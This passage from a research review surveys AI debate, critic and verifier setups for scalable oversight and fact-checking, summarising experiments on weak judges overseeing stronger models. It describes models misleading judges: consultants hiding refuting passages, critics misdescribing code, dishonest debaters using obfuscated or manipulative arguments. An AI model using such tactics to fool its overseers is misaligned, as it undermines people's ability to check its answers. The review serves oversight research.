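Later figures from Elasky and colleagues weaken the evidence for this condition. With the larger Qwen pair, one of the successes, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. The researchers concluded that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time. Problem difficulty must explain some of the drop, since critics tend to be wrong on hard problems. Still, a judge that really checked should correct some of its critic's errors and score higher than the critic. None of the successful judges clearly outscored its critic.

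Both conditions also failed on the same two pairs. The experiments therefore cannot show whether a judge that never checks would still gain from a much better critic. It probably would, because copying a better classifier's answers improves the score. Checking becomes important when the critic is unreliable or has a reason to mislead.

### Accepting the proposer's framing

A judge can check an answer extensively and still miss the error. On the logic puzzles, 89–100% of the wrong answers that judges accepted involved what Elasky and colleagues call frame inheritance, in which the judge adopted the proposer's rule and confirmed that the answer followed from it, without asking whether the rule fitted the puzzle.

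In one puzzle, the proposer described the output grid as four copies of the input, two of them mirrored. After consultancy, Opus 4.5 compared rows that the proposer had already matched, marked them correct and accepted an answer with 165 wrong cells, although one of the puzzle's worked examples contradicted the rule. In the debate on the same puzzle, the critic objected to the repeated copies but then dropped the objection. The judge reconsidered the objection, tested it against all five worked examples and rejected the answer.

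Critics also made the mistake of working within the proposer's framing in 85–100% of the reviewed cases where they endorsed a wrong answer. Elasky and colleagues suggest asking the judge to compare the proposer's framing with the critic's and name the check that would best distinguish them, but they have not tested this instruction.

On code, the weaker judges more often restated what a speaker had said without doing any checking. False objections were also more common on code, at 3–11% of problems compared with 1–2% on the puzzles. A critic can convincingly misdescribe a program's steps to a judge that does not run the program. A critic of factual claims could similarly misdescribe a long source that the judge does not reread.

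### Rebuttals add nothing measurable

The critic's opening statement produced almost all of the benefit. When Elasky and colleagues removed every later speech, the judges on the three successful pairs gave the same verdict on 94–99% of problems, and macro-F1 did not measurably change. On the smallest pair, rebuttals changed 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection, but did not make the judge more accurate overall.

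Limiting a debate to the critic's opening saves money by using fewer tokens. With the larger Qwen pair on code, this short debate used about 30,600 tokens per problem, compared with about 60,300 for a full debate. It was also more accurate than consultancy, which used 38,000.

This finding applies to judging a finished answer, whereas Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization* studies what happens when the judge's preferences select the answer. For each of 28 problems, the researchers sampled 50 answers and favoured those that the judge rated highest. Selection by the judge alone made the chosen programs less accurate because it rewarded persuasive mistakes. Adding a critic countered this. A round of rebuttals improved the choices further on code and logic but made them worse on formal mathematical proofs. A fact-checking system that generates many candidate verdicts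 and keeps the most convincing one would also risk rewarding persuasive mistakes.

### Prover-Verifier Deliberation

A critic can also question one part of an argument at a time, and the system can withhold an answer that does not survive. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, call their version Prover-Verifier Deliberation. It has no separate judge:

1. The prover chooses an answer and supports it with three to five small statements that can each be checked separately.
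2. The verifier accepts the argument, rejects it or challenges its weakest statement.
3. After a challenge, the prover defends that statement or changes its answer, and the verifier decides again.
4. If the verifier has not accepted or rejected the argument by its twelfth turn, the attempt counts as rejected.

The system treats an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. Other answers can go to a stronger model or a person. Coverage is the share of questions whose answer counts as reliable, and precision is the share of those answers that are correct.

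The design borrows from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. If a false claim survives each round with probability at most *q*, and the rounds are independent, its chance of surviving *T* rounds is at most *q*ᵀ. With *q* = 0.5, three rounds reduce the chance to at most 0.125. With language models, the rounds are not guaranteed to be independent, because a verifier that misses an error once may miss it every time. A later model in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops the assumption of independence and limits the two kinds of error separately.

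Sedoc and colleagues tested the method on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The models had no sources to consult.

| Method | Coverage | Precision | Accuracy on the rest | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, verified by Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% | About 3 |
| The same pair, stricter verifier | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% | About 6 |
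| GPT-5.4, verified by GPT-5.4 mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% | About 3 |
| Sonnet 4.6 playing both roles | 63% | 83.9% | 70.3% | 1 |
| Eight answers by Sonnet 4.6, all the same | 72% | 91.5% | 62.5% | 8 |

The prover in the first row got 76.8% of all questions right, so withholding the doubtful answers raised precision by 7.4 points. The stricter verifier, which was instructed to challenge by default, shows more clearly that right answers get withheld too. It accepted 129 answers, of which 116 were right, and withheld 69, of which 42 were right and 27 were wrong. This is acceptable if a person reviews the withheld answers, but otherwise the 42 right ones are wasted.

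Self-consistency had better coverage and precision than the stricter verifier, using about two more calls. But the two methods catch partly different errors. On 12 questions, all eight samples agreed on a wrong answer, and the verifier withheld eight of those answers. Where both methods were confident, precision was 96.3% at 54% coverage. The exact trade-off is uncertain, because another set of runs with the standard verifier gave 93.5% precision at 54.5% coverage.

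The verifier has to know enough to ask useful questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, Sonnet 4.6's answers were right less often when Haiku 4.5 accepted them (15.2%) than when it did not (22.3%). Sedoc and colleagues think that Haiku challenged arguments it partly understood and let through those it could not assess. With GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, the accepted answers were again right more often than the rest, at 59.0% against 31.0%.

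Another weakness is that the verifier may accept a claim without evidence, as it did in one published exchange about designing a quick test for a retrovirus. The prover stated that a laboratory must convert the virus's RNA to DNA before sequencing it. The verifier objected that modern machines can read RNA directly. The prover then made the weaker claim that conversion is the standard validated practice, and the verifier accepted it. The answer was correct, but the verifier had no evidence of standard practice beyond the prover's statement. In fact-checking, the prover should support its reply to a challenge with a passage that the verifier can read.

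### One factual claim under both designs

Congressman Griffith's claim about falling greenhouse emissions can illustrate both methods. A proposer might label the claim "supported" because emissions were lower in 2017 than in 2007, but leave out the estimated rise in carbon dioxide emissions in 2018.

A critic could object that the proposer chose the years that suit its verdict, since Griffith was speaking in 2020 and the most recent figure shows a rise. A judge that considers only the years the proposer chose would confirm that the 2017 figure is the lower one and accept the verdict. To check the criticism, the judge would have to work out which years "previous years" covers and read the 2018 figure for itself. If it then rejects "supported", it still has to choose among the three other verdicts, a second step that the programming and logic judges did not have to take.

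In Prover-Verifier Deliberation, the prover would list its two figures and then state that a fall between them establishes the claim. The verifier should challenge that last statement. If the prover then changes its answer to "conflicting evidence", which is the gold verdict, the system withholds that answer because it changed. If the prover argues that one year's rise does not cancel a ten-year fall, a lenient verifier might accept, and the system would release the wrong verdict marked as reliable.

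Withholding an answer differs from the verdict "not enough evidence". A prover can defend that verdict like any other and have it accepted. A fact-checking system would need to report the two separately so that readers could tell a gap in the evidence from a disagreement between models.

### Measuring the conditions on factual claims

Nobody appears to have tested the two conditions on open-web fact-checking. Elasky and colleagues describe transfer to tasks without programmatic checks as a hypothesis, and recommend measuring the critic's advantage on a small labelled sample before using debate. For factual claims, such a test could work as follows:

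1. Take several hundred claims with known verdicts and give every model the same retrieved passages.
2. Have one model propose a verdict with reasons for each claim.
3. Ask the judge and the critic separately whether each proposed verdict is right, and compare their macro-F1. This measures the first condition.
4. Show the judge each proposal twice, once with a sound criticism and once with a misleading one. A judge that follows both is repeating the critic, while one that follows only the sound criticism is checking it.

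The fourth step uses the same claims for good and bad criticism, which removes the difference in claim difficulty that makes the Qwen judge's recall figures hard to interpret.

Some models are probably enough better than others at fact-checking to be useful as critics. When Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten judges identical evidence, accuracy on AVeriTeC ranged from 48.0% to 72.0%. But no judge was best on all three datasets, and the largest of three Qwen models was the most accurate of them on FEVER and the least accurate on AVeriTeC. A developer therefore cannot assume that a bigger model will be a better critic, or that an advantage measured on Wikipedia claims will hold for political ones. The judges were also choosing verdicts themselves, and different models may be better at checking a verdict that another model proposed.

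The sample would have to be fairly large. Elasky and colleagues used 120 puzzles and could only place the Gemini pair's gain between 6 and 23 points. Errors in the gold verdicts could also distort the result. An automated review of BigCodeBench, the programming benchmark behind their earlier negative results, flagged problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks. A critic that correctly pointed out one of these problems could be marked wrong. Fact-checkers also disagree about verdicts, particularly on cherry-picked claims like Griffith's, so someone should read the cases where the critic contradicts the gold verdict before counting them as the critic's errors.

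## Judges who know less than the debaters

The critics in the coding and logic tests helped judges who could already see the whole problem. Irving and colleagues proposed debate for harder cases, where the judge could not settle the question alone. In fact-checking, such a judge might be a reader with no time to read a 300-page report, or a small model that cannot process all the sources at once.

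### Why a limited judge might still decide correctly

If two debaters disagree about a conclusion, they must also disagree about some step that leads to it. A debate can narrow the dispute to that step, so the judge only has to check that one. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice states how many primes there are up to a million. She must also state how many lie in the lower half, which fixes the number in the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about twenty splits, a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

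In the mathematical version of debate, the judge has only polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Debate then lets the judge settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes.

The proof assumes that both debaters play optimally. If Bob points to the wrong half, Alice's false total goes undetected. A debate follows one line of argument out of many, so its result is good evidence only if each debater chose the strongest reply. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where one game between strong players is evidence about which opening move was better.

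The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used an image classifier as the judge, which had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when one player chose pixels to support the true digit and an opponent chose pixels to support a false one. The players could choose which pixels to reveal but could not alter them. This condition is essential because debate is of little use if the judge has no reliable evidence to check the claims against.

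The original proof also gives the honest debater unlimited computing power, which no real model has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes that requirement. In the simplest version, one debater writes out a complete argument, the opponent points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater does little more work than solving the problem would take, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is.

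One of their examples is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. A model doing the review leaves out one study because of a flaw in its methods, and estimates that three in four people would agree about the flaw. If the opponent disputes the estimate, human raters look at that study alone, and the first model wins if close to three-quarters of them see the flaw. This version guarantees the honest side a win in only 60% of debates, though repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises the figure. It also needs more human judgments if small errors in them could change the final conclusion.

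A dishonest debater may quickly produce a long argument with a flaw that an honest opponent could not find in any practical amount of time. Unless the opponent can name the faulty step, the judge has no specific step to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this "obfuscated argument problem" by limiting their proof to arguments that a person could check completely, given enough time.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, studied how a judge's wrong verdicts affect models that learn from them. For some problems, debaters that would make at most *d* mistakes under a perfect judge make a number proportional to *k* × *d* if the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, *k* wrong labels add about *k* mistakes plus a smaller amount. Debaters can also learn more slowly when they oppose each other. In one constructed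 problem, opposed debaters gave wrong answers in up to half of all rounds, while cooperating ones gave at most one wrong answer. These results concern training, so a fact-checking system that holds a separate debate on each claim and learns nothing from the verdicts would not accumulate errors in this way.

### Hidden passages and genuine quotations

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested judges who could not see the text in dispute. The questions were about science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens, and each had one right and one wrong answer. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. A program searched the story for every quotation in their arguments and marked exact matches as genuine, and the judge was told to trust only the marked quotations.

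The table gives accuracy with GPT-4 Turbo as debater or consultant. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate | Judge reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more (estimate) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Debate brought the human judges close to the accuracy of people who had read the story. Accuracy rose to 94% when Khan and colleagues kept only the human verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, which covered 65% of the questions.

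They also varied how persuasive the speakers were, for example by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. More persuasive debaters made the model judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. A consultant defending the wrong answer can leave out the passage that refutes it, whereas an opponent in a debate has a reason to quote that passage. The most common error in consultancy was that the human judge never got the consultant to produce the key quotation. In debates, the most common error was a weak case for the right answer, usually with badly chosen quotations.

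The quotation check matters as much as the opponent. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence, because otherwise a debater could invent a different story in which its answer is correct, and the judge could not tell. Adding more debaters would not solve this, since the judge would have to trust them too.

### When the judge can read the passage

The model judge in that experiment was about 17 points more accurate with the story than with the debate. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as debater and four models as judges. When the answer was in an article, every judge again did best by reading the article itself. When the judges could not see the article, debate helped all of them except the weakest, Gemma 7B.

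When only the debaters can read the article, the judge sees just the parts they pass on and cannot recover what they leave out. A judge with the whole article can check each argument against the text, so the debaters' only remaining advantage is that they may reason better than the judge.

On questions without a hidden article, such as mathematics and logic, that advantage made little difference. Debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly and had no reliable effect on Gemini 1.0 Pro. It made Gemma 7B less accurate, and it did the same to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. Later tests on critics and on DebateCV, in which the judge could see everything, also gave mixed results.

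Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every type of question, but the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. They therefore looked at cases where the speaker argued for the answer it would have chosen on its own. For questions with an article, that answer was right 88% of the time. Judges then noticed wrong answers much more often in debate than in consultancy, but they also rejected more right ones.

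This can lower overall accuracy, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the speaker is right on 88 of 100 questions. In consultancy, the judge accepts 95% of the right answers and rejects 20% of the wrong ones, which gives about 86 correct verdicts. In debate, the judge accepts 88% of the right answers and rejects 50% of the wrong ones, which gives about 83. Consultancy did lead to more accurate verdicts overall on the questions with an article. A newsroom might still prefer debate if publishing a false claim does more harm than holding back a true one.

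### Judges with strong prior beliefs

Irving and colleagues worried that human judges might believe whatever they want to hear. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, the other may be unable to change the judge's mind. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this on 121 claims about COVID-19 from Check-COVID. Half of their 68 judges held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. Each judge called a claim true or false, questioned two GPT-4o speakers (debate) or one (consultancy) over three rounds, and then decided again. There were 448 sessions of each format.

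| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues report that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, by 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 points among sceptics, though the difference for sceptics was unreliable. But debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The advantages differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate.

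Consultants could persuade judges in either direction, though they succeeded more often when they argued for the right answer. Judges who started with the wrong answer changed it in 74.7% of sessions with a consultant who argued for the right one. Judges who started with the right answer gave it up in 50.7% of sessions with a consultant who argued against it (60.5% among mainstream judges). Across all sessions, mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates.

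Debate also made people's confidence more realistic. The Brier score measures the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome. Lower is better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancy.

The comparison is flawed, however, because the debate judges had already had practice and were probably more careful, which may account for part of debate's lead. All the judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well.

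The evidence was also less reliable than in Khan's experiment. Debaters could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, and GPT-4o had expanded the short search excerpts into longer texts. Some model judges had instructions to treat evidence as verified if it came with a web address, but an address does not prove that the page contains that evidence.

The judges never read the sources, so the experiment cannot show whether debate works better than giving judges the sources. In the PROClaim tests, GPT-5 mini working alone with retrieved passages did better than these judges, though it is a newer model and was tested on a different selection of Check-COVID claims. When the evidence is available, giving it directly to a model is probably worth trying before debate.

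Rahman and colleagues then replaced the people with model judges. GPT-4o was 69.8% accurate after debates, about the same as the human judges. Giving it a persona with the background and COVID-19 beliefs of one of the human judges raised its accuracy to 78.5% if the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% if they didn't. Its verdicts after debates matched those of the corresponding human judges 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one, so the gain in accuracy is hard to explain as better imitation of human judgment. The gain may not carry over to other models or subjects.

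Another test used only model judges to assess 184 climate claims, about four-fifths of them true. Consultants raised accuracy when they argued for the right answer and lowered it sharply when they argued for the wrong one. Debate gave steadier results, although GPT-4o's accuracy depended partly on whether the debater with the right answer spoke first. Because the test had no human judges, it cannot measure how people's beliefs about climate change affect their verdicts.

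### ED2D and its effect on readers

A debate can also serve as an explanation for readers after the system has reached its verdict. Han, Ma and colleagues, in *Beyond Detection*, a paper from the AAAI conference in 2026, measured what such explanations do to readers' beliefs. Their system, ED2D, has two teams of four GPT-4o agents, one arguing that a claim is true and the other that it is fake. A debate has five stages:

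1. Both teams make opening statements.
2. They rebut each other's case.
3. In a free debate, the system picks out up to five people, things or concepts in the claim, searches Wikipedia for them and labels each result as supporting, refuting or neutral. The teams use these results in their arguments.
4. Both teams make closing statements.
5. A panel of model judges scores the teams on factuality, sources, reasoning, clarity and ethics. The two scores on each quality add up to seven, so the teams cannot tie.

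The table shows percent accuracy on two older collections of true and fake news and on Snopes25, a set of 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes examined between January and June 2025.

| Method | Weibo21 | FakeNewsDataset | Snopes25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o revising its own answer, with evidence | 78.3 | 75.1 | 69.3 |
| Debate between two agents, with evidence | 78.5 | 77.2 | 70.7 |
| RoBERTa, a small fine-tuned classifier | 79.8 | 81.2 | 75.3 |
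| The five stages without evidence | 82.2 | 81.7 | 74.1 |
| ED2D | 83.6 | 84.5 | 77.9 |

ED2D was the most accurate on all three, but it used far more model calls than the single model, and the comparison did not control for this. On Snopes25, it beat RoBERTa, a 2019 classifier that writes no arguments, by only 2.6 points.

Han and colleagues then recruited 200 people to judge Snopes25 claims. Half saw claims that ED2D had classified correctly, and half saw claims it had misclassified. Within each half, groups of 25 read the claim alone, with ED2D's verdict and debate, with the Snopes article, or with all of these. Everyone judged ten true and ten false claims, and knew that some explanations might come from an unreliable AI system. The table shows the percentage of claims that readers judged correctly.

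| What readers saw | False claims, ED2D right | True claims, ED2D right | False claims, ED2D wrong | True claims, ED2D wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 63.6 | 67.4 | 59.6 | 68.8 |
| ED2D | 80.4 | 81.2 | 42.0 | 52.0 |
| Snopes | 85.6 | 88.8 | 81.2 | 82.8 |
| ED2D and Snopes | 88.0 | 92.4 | 68.0 | 75.6 |

Han and colleagues describe ED2D's correct explanations as comparable to the experts', although readers of the Snopes articles were five to eight points more accurate. When ED2D was wrong, its readers did worse than people who had seen only the claim. Their average belief in the false claims rose from 3.80 to 4.44 on a seven-point scale, and they became more willing to share them. Readers given both the debate and the Snopes article did better than those who saw only the claim, but worse than those given the article alone.

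ED2D's explanations were about equally persuasive whether its verdict was right or wrong, moving readers towards the verdict by 14 to 17 points when it was right and by 17 to 18 points when it was wrong. ED2D still helps on average because it is right more often than not. If the claims in the trial were typical of Snopes25, the explanations would raise readers' accuracy from about 65% to 73%. A reader who accepted every verdict would reach 77.9%, so studying the debates did not help people spot the system's mistakes well enough to do better than that.

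People who had read correct ED2D explanations later judged ten new claims without help and got 75.9% right, compared with 66.9% for those who had read none. Nobody tested whether incorrect explanations make people worse at judging new claims.

### Whether debate favours the truth

The trial by Han and colleagues is weaker evidence against debate than it first appears. Readers saw ED2D's verdict along with the arguments, so the verdict alone may have caused much of the shift. In the cases ED2D got wrong, the wrong side had already convinced a panel of model judges, so those debates were probably more misleading than average. In the experiments by Khan and by Rahman, people heard both sides before anyone gave a verdict, and debate made them more accurate.

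Even then, style can sway the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one debate between models about a detective story with a known culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon or faulty logic. This moved verdicts 8.6 points towards that side, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit, though the true effect could be anywhere from about 3 to 14 points. Liu and colleagues had kept only debates in which the style changed the verdict of at least one model judge, so manipulative styles that aren't selected this way may have a smaller effect. Debate is also supposed to let each side point out the other's faulty logic, but they left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not respond to the manipulation.

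This evidence suggests that debate helps judges find the truth more than hearing a single speaker who may be defending the wrong answer. Debate worked best when the quotations were genuine and an opponent could find the passage that the other side left out. Judges still do better when they can read the source themselves, and most fact-checking systems can give the judge model the passages they retrieve. Debate is therefore most useful when the evidence is too long or too technical for the judge, but none of these experiments tested that case on real news claims.

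The safest way to show readers a debate may be to leave out the verdict. Han and colleagues could test this by giving one group of readers the ED2D debates without the verdicts and checking whether they still follow the wrong side as often as the right one.

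## What more debaters add without a separate verifier

A fact-checking system can also omit the judge, use the saved model calls for more debaters, and take their majority answer as the verdict. Whether this helps depends largely on how often the debaters are wrong about the same claims.

### Why independent votes help

Suppose three models each give the right verdict on 70% of claims, only two verdicts are possible, and the models' errors are unrelated. The majority is right when all three models are right or exactly two are:

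0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

Majority voting among three models that are each 70% accurate raises accuracy to 78.4% without any discussion, provided their errors are independent. If the models always give the same answer, accuracy stays at 70% and two of the three calls are wasted.

Real models fall somewhere in between. As a simplification, assume that the three give one shared answer on a fraction *r* of the claims and answer independently on the rest. The correlation between their errors is then also *r*, and the accuracy of the majority is

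70% × *r* + 78.4% × (1 − *r*)

At *r* = 0.5 this gives 74.2%, and at *r* = 0.9 only 70.8%.

Voting lowers accuracy on claims that mislead most models. If three independent models each have a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right 35.2% of the time.

With more than two possible verdicts, a vote can be right even if each voter is usually wrong, because the right verdict only has to get more votes than any other. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove that the result becomes almost certain to be right as the number of independent voters grows, provided each voter is more likely to choose the right verdict than any other. Their main guarantee applies only to large panels, and needs more than 100 voters when there are four possible verdicts and the right one leads by 20 percentage points.

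### Why discussion may add nothing on average

Choi and colleagues also model what happens when debaters read each other's answers. In their model, a debater's belief works like a tally. Suppose the tally stands at seven for the right answer and three for a wrong one, so the debater answers correctly with a probability of 0.7. It then reads three answers and adds them to the tally. If all three are right, its belief in the right answer rises to 10/13, or 77%. If all three are wrong, it falls to 7/13, or 54%. When the other debaters are also right 70% of the time, an average of 2.1 of the three answers are right, and the expected belief is

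(7 + 2.1) / 13 = 0.7

The debater may end up better or worse informed, but its expected belief does not change, which makes the process a martingale. This result holds only if the debaters whose answers a debater reads are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. Copies of one model that all read each other's answers meet this condition. For debaters with different abilities, Choi and colleagues prove a similar result about the group as a whole.

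The theorem depends on debaters counting answers without giving true ones more weight. If a model accepts sound arguments more often than bad ones, discussion will raise its accuracy. Only experiments can establish whether models do this.

Choi and colleagues ran such experiments on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, common sense and human preferences, but not fact-checking. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

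| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Five debaters, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Five debaters, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Majority of five models, no discussion | 76.9 | 72.4 |

With Qwen, plain voting led only because of the two mathematics tests. On the other five benchmarks, two rounds of debate scored about one point higher than voting with Qwen and about one point lower with Llama. Debate therefore did some harm in mathematics and made little difference elsewhere.

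In another test, debaters had to keep right answers but could change wrong ones. This raised Qwen's accuracy after five rounds to 82.9%, but it amounts to adding a perfect verifier, which no real system has. Choi and colleagues then used the majority answer in place of the right one, for example by having debaters keep any answer that matched it. The best of these versions reached 76.3%, slightly below plain voting.

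### One model in three roles

Ji's experiment is closer to fact-checking. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat decided whether a given text supported a claim or an answer written by a model. A sceptic looked for contradictions and missing support, an advocate accepted paraphrases and direct inferences, and a domain expert checked names, quantities and relations. Each gave a verdict alone, then read the others' arguments and could revise its verdict. Two matching verdicts settled the case, and the sceptic could reject a claim only if no two verdicts matched.

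Ji used four benchmarks introduced earlier, plus HaluEval, which contains invented answers to questions, and a set that joined WiCE claims in groups of four. A joined claim counted as supported only if all four parts were supported. The table gives accuracy in percent and, in brackets, 95% confidence intervals for the difference. An error correlation of 1 means two roles were wrong on exactly the same items, and 0 means their errors were unrelated.

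| Dataset | GPT-5 mini alone | Panel | Difference | Error correlation, advocate and expert | Error correlation, sceptic and advocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | 76.8 | 85.3 | +8.5 (4.5 to 12.4) | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Joined WiCE claims | 48.5 | 50.5 | +2.0 (0.8 to 3.5) | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| RAGTruth | 63.8 | 65.8 | +2.0 (−0.2 to 4.2) | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| HaluEval | 82.4 | 82.9 | +0.5 (−1.9 to 2.9) | 0.93 | 0.79 |
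| WiCE | 82.8 | 80.9 | −2.0 (−3.9 to 0.0) | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| SciFact | 81.3 | 76.9 | −4.4 (−6.9 to −2.0) | 0.89 | 0.38 |

The gain on joined claims is statistically reliable but of little use. Half of those claims were supported, so guessing would score 50%. The panel correctly labelled only 3.8% of the supported claims, and GPT-5 mini only 0.2%.

These differences do not isolate the effect of debate, because GPT-5 mini is not the panel's model. Against a reasoning model, the panel's gain on VitaminC became a small loss, and the panel also trailed by 2.3 points on both RAGTruth and WiCE. That comparison is also unclear, because the reasoning model's 90.9% on VitaminC implies 89.6% for the panel instead of the 85.3% in the table, so the panel's results had changed too. Ji says the study's largest limitation is that it did not test a single GPT-5.5 Chat model.

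Ji measured how much each of the panel's second-round arguments differed in meaning from everything in the first round, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The median was 0.068, so most second-round arguments repeated earlier ones, although a few may still have been useful.

The panel mainly differed from the single model in how readily it accepted claims. On VitaminC, it recognised 76.4% of the supported claims, compared with 58.4% for GPT-5 mini, and did about equally well on the unsupported ones. On RAGTruth, it caught more unsupported answers but wrongly rejected more supported ones. A stricter or more lenient standard can raise accuracy on one dataset and lower it on another, even if the panel reads the evidence no better than the single model. The change of model may have caused some of these shifts.

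The advocate and the expert were usually wrong on the same claims, with an error correlation of 0.86 over all datasets. Since two votes decided a case, these two roles could settle most verdicts on their own. If all three roles were that closely correlated, a panel of voters who were each 70% accurate would be only 71.2% accurate under the simple model above. The sceptic's errors were more independent on WiCE and SciFact, but those are the two datasets where the panel scored below GPT-5 mini. A role can make a model err on different claims from the other voters just by making it too strict.

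The debaters' reported confidence did not help in deciding which of them to believe. Debaters that reported 0.9 or more were right about 58% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those that reported 0.6 to 0.7.

Ji also tested whether better role descriptions would solve the problem, using a program that repeatedly rewrote the instructions based on the panel's errors. The best rewrite raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.2% on 120 new items. The original panel had abstained on all seven newly correct items, and abstentions were scored as errors. The panel got 49 items wrong under the original instructions and all seven rewrites, so combining the rewrites could not have fixed them.

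One result does favour discussion. On WiCE, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 78.8% when the debaters could not see the previous round's arguments. Even with those arguments, the panel did no better than a single smaller model.

### Debate against single models with similar budgets

Several other studies paid closer attention to how much computation debate uses, though none of them tested fact-checking claims. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, compared five debate methods with one model reasoning step by step in a single call. They tested four models on nine benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, for a total of 36 settings. Although the debates made about six calls per question, no method was significantly better than the single call in more than five settings, and the method of Du and colleagues was significantly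 worse in 15.

Self-consistency was even harder to beat. With GPT-4o mini, it scored highest on five of the seven benchmarks where Zhang and colleagues could apply it. Debate's clearest win with this model was on the programming benchmark HumanEval, where a method called AgentVerse scored 85.6%, compared with 78.1% for step-by-step reasoning. But AgentVerse also runs and evaluates the program on such tasks, so a verifier probably accounts for at least part of that win.

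*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested whether the content of the other debaters' arguments matters. Each team had ten copies of one small model, which answered over three rounds and then voted. In debate, each copy read the answers of the other nine. In one control, the copies revised their answers alone, and in another, they read arguments about unrelated problems. The tasks were school mathematics with unusually large numbers (GSM-Hard) and difficult examination questions in subjects such as physics, logic and accounting (MMLU-Hard). The table gives accuracy in percent.

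| Task and model | One answer | Revised alone | Unrelated arguments | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.6 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 24.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 | 20.7 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 39.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.3 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 60.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 53.7 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 62.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 | 45.0 |

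Debate scored lower than solitary revision in every row, although Llama's differences were within the margin of error. It also used two to three times as many tokens, mainly because every debater read nine other answers. On GSM-Hard, Qwen gained 33 points over one answer through debate, but copies that revised alone gained 35 points, so the gain did not depend on the exchange.

Qwen's behaviour on MMLU-Hard resembles the martingale. After reading each other's responses, debaters abandoned 12.9% of their right answers and corrected 18.9% of their wrong ones. If about 60% of the answers were right, as the team's score suggests, debaters lost and gained about eight right answers per hundred. Agreement within the team reached 90.1%, so a user would have seen near-unanimous verdicts that were wrong about four times in ten. On GSM-Hard, Qwen's debaters corrected more wrong answers than they abandoned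 right ones, but copies that worked alone still did better. Bertalanič and Fortuna limit their conclusion to small, identical models without assigned roles.

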